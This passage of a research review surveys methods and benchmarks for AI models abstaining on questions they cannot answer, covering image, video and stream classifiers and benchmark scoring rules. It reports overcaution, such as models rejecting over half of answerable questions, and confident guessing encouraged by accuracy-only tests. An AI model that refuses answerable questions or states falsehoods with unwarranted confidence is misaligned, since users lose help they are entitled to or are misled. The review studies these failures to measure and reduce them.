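| BLIP2, 10% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 26.0% | 14.3% |
| InstructBLIP, 10% | 25.1% | 9.3% | 33.5% | 10.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 10% | 25.1% | 8.2% | 45.4% | 11.3% |
| BLIP2, 20% | 24.1% | 14.9% | 47.3% | 21.7% |
| InstructBLIP, 20% | 57.7% | 17.2% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 20% | 59.3% | 16.5% | 72.7% | 19.5% |

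ReCoVERR is meant to raise coverage while keeping errors within a set limit. It answered many more questions, but it exceeded the 10% limit with all three models. The gain also looks smaller when methods are compared at similar coverage. With BLIP2, a plain threshold set for the 20% limit gave nearly the same result (24.1% coverage and 14.9% errors) as ReCoVERR set for the 10% limit. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is more convincing. ReCoVERR had an 11.3% error rate at 45.4% coverage, compared with about 13% for the plain threshold, estimated by linear interpolation between its two results.

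Most of the clues come from the same model processing the same picture, so if the model mistakes a grey tile for a white one, its follow-up answers may repeat the mistake and appear to confirm its original answer.

Several later methods estimate the model's uncertainty instead of looking for more clues in the image. VL-Uncertainty, from 2024, rephrases the question, alters the image and measures how much the answers vary. Another method from that year fits a logistic regression to the model's scores for possible first tokens of its answer. He and Chen compared both on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. For separating answerable from unanswerable questions, VL-Uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.61, ordinary semantic entropy 0.69 and the logistic regression 0.91.

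### Unanswerable questions that models answer anyway

He and Chen made that comparison on VAD-R, a test they published in September 2026. Many earlier tests contain accidental cues that reveal which questions are unanswerable. One makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier that saw only the images could identify the unanswerable cases more than 99% of the time. VAD-R uses unedited photographs and leaves out questions whose wording reveals the label. Its test set has 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. A person checked 100 of the labels and explanations and confirmed 93.

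The researchers first gave models only the image and the question. They then asked the models to judge whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained when simply asked | Unanswerable: judged unanswerable | Answerable: judged answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
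| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |

Most models could recognise an unanswerable question when asked to look for one but seldom did so unprompted. They had particular difficulty with counting, where every model abstained on fewer than 13% of the unanswerable questions. Asking models to judge first whether a question was answerable only partly solved the problem, because some then rejected many answerable questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than half of the answerable questions.

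Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hidden states distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions even when the prompt didn't ask for a judgement. He and Chen averaged the hidden states for each kind of question, using the prompts that did ask for a judgement, and took the direction from one average to the other. When the model was about to answer directly, the position of its hidden state along that direction separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.90. The open reasoning models that attempted unsolvable maths problems showed a similar gap between their hidden states and their answers. He and Chen suspect that ordinary training causes this gap by rewarding models for giving an answer.

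### Making the model choose first

Their repair, Rep2Act, trains the model to write a letter before anything else: A for answerable or U for unanswerable. It then explains its reasoning and either answers or says what is missing. One part of the training widens the gap between the model's raw scores for the two letters, v_A and v_U:

loss = max(0, 1 − s · (v_A − v_U))

Here s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If the question is answerable and A's score is 0.4 higher than U's, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero once the difference is 1. Another part of the loss makes the correct explanation more probable after the right letter than after the wrong one, so that the model doesn't write U and then answer anyway. A small classifier also uses the hidden states to estimate the probability that the question is answerable. The system takes a weighted average of this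 probability and the one from the letter scores, with weights chosen on separate questions, and picks A if the result is at least 0.5.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 56.7% of the test questions before training and 86.3% afterwards, while the 7-billion-parameter version improved from 59.3% to 88.7%. The smaller model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 13.3% to 86.0%. Before training it had attempted every answerable question, but afterwards it abstained on 13.3% of them. Ordinary training on the same kind of examples led to less cautious behavior, with the model abstaining on 63.3% of the unanswerable questions and answering 92.0% of the answerable ones.

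The training transferred poorly to other kinds of unanswerable questions. On two other test sets, Rep2Act chose correctly 56.8% and 55.4% of the time. The untrained model did so 53.3% and 50.6% of the time, and guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy on three standard sets of image questions fell by at most 0.64 points.

A filter again did nearly as well as training the model to abstain. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the logistic regression on first-token scores classified 87.3% of the VAD-R questions correctly without changing the model, compared with 88.3% for Rep2Act. But the filter can't explain what is missing. When the researchers asked the 3-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained to abstain, to complete the sentence "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because", it often gave a wrong reason.

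### Fewer frames from a video

Researchers can remove evidence from a video in measured steps. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips. The model received up to 18 frames from each clip and stated its confidence.

Raising the threshold reduced the error rate. With no threshold, the model answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. At 0.71, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong. At 0.92, it answered 17.3%, or 52 questions, and got one wrong. The control was coarse because the model mostly stated round values such as 0.7 and 0.9, so moving the threshold from 0.83 to 0.92 cut the share of questions answered from 63.0% to 17.3%.

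Ortiz then reduced the evidence to six frames. The median confidence stayed at 0.9. The average probability of the chosen option, measured with a separate prompt, rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence the model has.

The results only partly support this. Ortiz acknowledges that neighbouring frames often show the same thing, so removing two thirds of them doesn't remove two thirds of the information. Without a threshold, accuracy fell by just 3.8 points and average stated confidence fell by 3.2, about as expected from a well-calibrated model. At the 0.71 threshold, coverage dropped to 53.7% while the error rate stayed at 9.3%.

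Other results are more worrying. When the model saw six frames from only the first half of each clip, its accuracy with the separate prompt fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The overall error rate was stable, but it may have risen for some types of question and fallen for others. With six frames spread over the whole clip, the model still answered 81% of the questions about what a scene contains, and its accuracy on them fell from 92.6% to 86.4%. On questions about causes and the order of events, it answered fewer but got a higher share of those right. Each type had only 100 questions, so chance could explain some of these differences.

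### Comparing a caption with a memory

To avoid relying on token probabilities for captions, Sarkar and colleagues use a separate model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers. An image and a text that match get similar lists. The simplest score is the similarity between the image's list and the proposed caption's list. But this similarity varies among equally good captions and tends to be higher for some subjects than others.

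Their January 2026 method adds a memory of captioned images. The system finds the stored images most similar to the new one and averages the numerical representations of their captions, giving more weight to closer matches. It then compares the proposed caption with this average. It also scores altered captions in which other nouns replace the original ones, and the proposed caption gets a high final score only if it scores higher than they do. For classification, the other possible labels take the place of the altered captions. The method needs no training and no answers marked right or wrong.

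The table gives the AURC, where lower is better. The predictions are the same within each column, so the differences come only from ranking.

| Memory | Captions of everyday photographs | Breeds of pet | Captions of chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.136 | 0.169 | 0.264 |
| Large general collection | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.252 |
| Images of the same kind | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.137 |
| Small collection of flowers | – | 0.228 | – |

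A general collection of about 15 million images was enough for everyday photographs but hardly helped with X-rays. A memory of X-rays nearly halved the AURC on X-rays. That was a bigger improvement than replacing the comparison model with one built for medicine, which gave an AURC of 0.164 without a memory. The wrong memory can make results worse, as the flower images did with pets, so developers should compare any new memory with having none. The X-ray test didn't check the other medical details in a caption, because the reference captions only named a category.

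### Steering with separate features

Steering with one general direction made text models abstain from nearly everything. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried a more selective version in November 2026. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, and for others that were more active when it correctly answered. They then changed the hidden state h while the model read the prompt:

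h ← h + g · α · (v_abstain − v_answer)

Each v is the sum of three feature directions, and α sets the strength. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the abstention features are already active, which should protect answerable questions.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The last three columns come from MM-UPD, which pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers the first question correctly and abstains on the second. The entropy filter withholds an answer when the model's token probabilities are too spread out.

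| Method | UNK-VQA: right answers | UNK-VQA: correct abstentions | Pairs: right option missing | Pairs: options don't fit | Pairs: wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Prompt to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Entropy filter | 29.0% | 49.8% | 40.3% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Steering and prompt | 4.0% | 95.8% | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

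On UNK-VQA, steering raised correct abstentions by 17.1 points but reduced correct answers by 6.0 points, or about one in six. The loss was much smaller on MM-UPD, where accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Steering did slightly better than the entropy filter on UNK-VQA, but beat it on only one of the three kinds of pair. A plain instruction to abstain beat steering on the other two kinds, although it severely reduced the model's accuracy on UNK-VQA.

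The dictionary of features added little on UNK-VQA, where the harmonic mean of the two figures was 38.7 with the features and 38.2 with an ordinary steering direction. Hasanov and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the method to make a model less cautious, or strengthen it to suppress legitimate answers. They did not test whether the method causes more needless abstention in some languages or for some groups of people, and they recommend checking this before any high-stakes use.

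### Waiting for more of a live stream

A system that watches live video can wait for more evidence when it needs it. *StreamSense* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges each second of a stream as positive or negative in tone, or as normal or offensive. A reviewer might say that a film is very reminiscent of *District 9*, and no model could reliably classify that sentence alone, because it could be praise until the next sentence shows that it is a complaint.

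A small encoder reads the last 32 seconds of images, speech and sound and gives a label with a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The system calls a large vision-language model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, if the label has just changed or if the encoder's confidence is below

0.5 + 0.5 · d / 19

where d is the number of seconds since the large model last gave a judgement. The encoder needs a confidence of only 0.55 after two seconds but 0.76 after ten, and after 19 seconds the system always calls the large model.

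The large model can still postpone, and does so if its own confidence is below 1 − 0.5 · e / 7, where e is the number of seconds since either model last gave a judgement. This threshold starts at 0.93 and falls to 0.5 after seven seconds, when the system has to decide.

The table gives accuracy on two sets of opinion videos, MOSI and MOSEI, and on HateClipSeg, a set of videos with hateful and other offensive content.

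| System | Seconds sent to the large model | Seconds postponed | MOSI | MOSEI | HateClipSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 0% | 71.7% | 76.5% | 64.0% |
| Large model alone | 100% | 0% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 68.5% |
| StreamSense without postponing | 20% | 0% | 78.4% | 83.0% | 68.7% |
| StreamSense | 27% | 17% | 81.2% | 85.6% | 72.1% |

The full system averaged 0.3 seconds per judgement, compared with 0.8 for the large model alone. Wang and colleagues report that it was also more accurate, but they don't explain how they scored the postponed seconds. If they excluded those seconds, StreamSense judged only 83% of the stream, and the large model would probably also have scored higher if it could skip its least confident 17%. The version that never postpones allows a fairer comparison. It matched the large model on offensive content and was about 2.5 points less accurate on opinions,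 with a fifth as many calls to the large model.

The encoder's confidence was good enough for deciding when to call the large model but not for deciding when to wait. A version without the large model postponed 43% of the stream and did worse than the full system on all three sets. Relying on the encoder's confidence may also expose the system to the attacks on multimodal cascades, in which altered images forced expensive calls. In a moderation service, each postponement also leaves a possibly offensive stream unjudged for longer.

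## How tests score answers and abstentions

StreamSense's accuracy depends on how its developers counted the seconds it postponed, and anyone testing a system that can decline to answer must similarly decide how to count abstentions. Most well-known tests report plain accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. This is Chow's rule with λ = 0, under which a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

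### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model takes a test on people's birthdays and hasn't learned any of them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a guess of 10 September has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses gets a few more right and ranks above one that abstains.

The same article gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that the questions were chosen to have a single indisputable answer and to be ones that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

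| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse their order. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the other model −4, so a program that always abstained would outscore both.

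*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this incentive to explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. A model first learns from a huge body of text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would produce some, because many facts follow no pattern it could learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but developers tune and compare their models on popular tests, where that reply lowers the score.

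Kalai and colleagues checked ten such tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains false statements. They therefore argue that adding more hallucination tests would do little while the main tests continue to reward guessing.

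### Stating the penalty in the question

Their remedy is to tell the model, as part of each question, how much a mistake costs. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

t / (1 − t)

points. This is Chow's rule with λ = t / (1 − t). At t = 0.75, for example, the penalty is 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2). Some exams for people have worked in a similar way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates know the rule in advance.

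If evaluators kept the penalty for wrong answers secret, a model that often abstains would score best at some penalties, and one that answers more often would score best at others. If the question states the penalty, a single model could in principle score best at every penalty by answering more questions when the penalty is lower. Evaluators could check whether a model does this by comparing its right and wrong answers at different penalties, without asking it for a confidence score. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, where models repair software.

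A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. As Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, explains, this "open rubric" uses a different scale, on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. The two scales lead to the same decisions, because

open-rubric score = t + (1 − t) × penalty score

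The *Nature* paper includes an experiment with four leading models on SimpleQA questions. Moon reports that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but that at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a program that always abstains. On the open-rubric scale, a model's lead over that program is

coverage × (share of its answers that are right − t)

At t = 0.75, the instructions told each model to abstain if its confidence was below 75%, but fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were right. The models adjusted to the threshold, but not enough.

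### Whether models follow the stated rule

One objection to the proposal is that the resulting scores may be a poor measure of how well a model can predict its own errors, because models often don't adjust to the stated penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on school maths, graduate science and Humanity's Last Exam. The models' abstention rates hardly changed, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

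Wang and colleagues then applied Chow's threshold to the models' stated confidence to decide when to abstain, instead of leaving that decision to the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But the models were so overconfident that all ten scores were still below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained from every question.

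The way a test offers abstention can matter much more than the penalty. Moon tested the open rubric on 12 small open models, which were three training stages of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording. Another added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

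| Prompt | No stated rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points under every stated threshold, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered abstention. Other changes to the wording at t = 0.75 gave abstention rates between 9% and 55%. The four models in the *Nature* experiment, which are far larger, did respond to the threshold. Still, a model that abstains often under a stated penalty may be responding to the wording rather than the penalty. Tests that offer abstention in different ways are therefore hard to compare. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), for instance, adds "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions.

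Evaluators can also word prompts to discourage abstention. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA in which evaluators tell models that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that there is no penalty for being wrong. Scores from this version mainly measure how much a model knows and are not comparable with scores from tests that leave the model free to abstain.

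All of this is consistent with the argument about incentives. A model that ignores the penalty gets a low score, as the proposal intends, and its developers then have a reason to train it to do better. Moon's experiments suggest this training may be difficult. OLMo 3 7B, trained with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Another version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, this version answered 93% of the questions. These were small experiments on one model, and a large developer might do much better.

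High thresholds also make models harder to tell apart. Moon's models could answer about 47% of the questions correctly on average. At t = 0.9, always abstaining scores 0.900 on the open-rubric scale, and an average model that answered every question it could get right and abstained on the rest would score only 0.947. A test at that threshold needs many questions to distinguish a good model from one that always abstains.

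Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. Some errors do more harm than others, and a model can also express doubt by hedging or leaving out a detail. The ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does in a particular product, which the designers of a general test can't know. Kalai and colleagues consider a stated threshold a workable compromise, because developers can accept a somewhat arbitrary rule if everyone knows it in advance.

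### Three measures from one test

Evaluators can avoid choosing a single penalty by reporting how many answers were right and how many were wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, took roughly this approach in a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. The company that runs it, Artificial Analysis, publishes three measures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

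hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The denominator of the hallucination rate includes wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The index uses Chow's scoring with λ = 1, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting first on accuracy (79%) and the index (67). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

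An accuracy of 79% and an index of 67 mean that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. The table compares it with a hypothetical cautious model and a program that always abstains.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Invented cautious model | 40 | 5 | 55 | 8% | 35 |
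| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When Fable 5.2 answered, it was wrong about 13% of the time. But it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. This share, called its hallucination rate, could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are whole numbers. Users will see few errors if they ask mostly ordinary questions, but many if they often ask about things the model doesn't know.

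The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator shrinks as a model learns more. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five of the nine questions it didn't answer, its hallucination rate would rise to 12/16, or 75%, even though it made no new errors. A model can also have a low rate because it rarely answers, which may help explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third.

The index also stays the same when a model adds equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the earlier version of the test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, which left the index unchanged. At λ = 3, the same answers would have scored −0.6 for Fable 5 and −4.2 for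 Fable 5.1, both below the 0 that a model would get by always abstaining.

Scores have still improved a lot. When the test first appeared in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on the index, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 13 to 67 probably understates the progress.

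### Unknown to the model or unknown to everyone

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the more a model knows, the less it should abstain. Other tests use questions that can't be answered as asked, so a model should abstain no matter how much it knows.

AbstentionBench (2025), the broadest test of this second ability, evaluates 20 models on 20 datasets. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on math and science questions.

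By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more SimpleQA questions unattempted than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o did, perhaps because reasoning helped them identify questions they couldn't answer. The two findings are compatible. A model trying to recall a fact may detect that it can't settle on an answer, but a model working on an impossible problem can supply the missing information itself, as Liu and colleagues saw when models invented the fact missing from a maths problem. Reasoning doesn't guarantee frequent abstention on SimpleQA either, since o4-mini, also a reasoning model, abstained on only 1% of the questions.

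Xie and colleagues' study of searching and He and Chen's test with photographs both found that unanswerable questions remained a problem in 2026, at least for smaller models. Neither study compared models before and after reasoning training, so it is unclear whether the 24% drop would recur in the newest models.

A test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions needs to report a separate score for each kind. If half the questions are unanswerable and a correct abstention earns full credit, a program that always abstains scores 50%. A high score could come from good judgement about which questions are answerable or from a general reluctance to answer.

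### Hedged replies and unreliable judges

Even when a test reports abstentions separately, someone has to decide what counts as an abstention. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions from Korean regional policy reports. One question was how much the city of Cheongju had budgeted for an on-demand bus service in 2024, a figure the reports didn't contain. Their system, MARO, acknowledged that the figure was missing, then described general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. A reader could take that reply as an honest admission or a misleading answer.

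Khoeurn and colleagues therefore sorted replies into refusals, hedges and answers. A refusal here means declining because the evidence is missing, which is usually called abstention. They ran each system three times on 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. The table gives averages per run.

| System | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: hedged | Unanswerable: answered | Answerable: declined |
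|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.3 of 90 |
| MARO | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 of 90 |
| MARO with a final check that can withhold the answer | 6 | 4 | 0 | 9 of 90 |

MARO abstained on 80% of the unanswerable questions if hedges count as abstentions, and on none if they count as answers. Plain retrieval scored perfectly on the unanswerable questions under either rule, but it also declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered. It had retrieved at least one relevant passage for about half of those it wrongly declined.

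The language model that graded the replies judged abstention poorly. On the unanswerable questions, its grades matched only 45 of the human reviewers' 80 ratings, little better than a coin toss. A fixed rule applied to the text of the replies matched 67. These figures are rough because several reviewers rated the same 20 replies, and one reviewer accounted for 8 of the rule's 13 mismatches.

Moon found the reverse with short factual questions. A language model's grades matched carefully checked labels for 97.1% of a random sample of replies, while a simple program's grades matched for 83.8%. The program counted a reply as an abstention only if the first sentence contained a phrase such as "I abstain", but many models expressed doubt in other ways. When grading one reasoning model, the language model counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. Neither kind of automatic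 grading is reliably better, so evaluators need to check a sample of replies by hand for each new test.

A judge's scores can also depend on material other than the answer. Khoeurn and colleagues had their judge grade the same 100 answers with and without a record of MARO's checking step. Five answers scored higher when the judge saw the record, and none scored lower.

The ranking also depended on the mix of questions. On the 90 answerable questions, two simplified versions of MARO scored about 0.1 points higher than plain retrieval on a scale from 0 to 2. Over all 100 questions, they scored slightly lower, because plain retrieval earned full credit for declining the ten unanswerable ones. All these differences were within the margin of error, but either average reported alone would have made one approach look better.

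### What a fair report includes

A fair report gives coverage alongside the error rate, with separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions. It also explains how the evaluators counted hedges and how often their judge agreed with people.

When systems answer different shares of the questions, the report should compare their risk at the same coverage, as Zhang and colleagues did for trained models and filters. The SimpleQA figures alone aren't enough for this comparison, because gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only half as many questions as o4-mini. Matching their coverage would require a confidence score for each of o4-mini's answers.

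A false abstention occurs when a system declines a question it could have answered correctly. SimpleQA's three grades don't show how many of gpt-5-thinking-mini's abstentions were false, so a system that withholds many correct answers can look careful. An evaluator can estimate the number of false abstentions by asking for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did.

A test should count everything the system does to reach a decision, including extra samples, searches and calls to other models. MARO made at least 3.4 times as many model calls as plain retrieval. Its answers were more complete, but Khoeurn and colleagues found no reliable gain in correctness. Simplified versions of MARO gave answers that were about as complete while using less than a third of its input tokens.

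Such comparisons need a trivial baseline, such as always answering, always retrieving or always abstaining. Always abstaining requires no model, yet it beat all four leading models in the *Nature* experiment at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2's current answers would beat always abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about six or seven times the credit for a right one.
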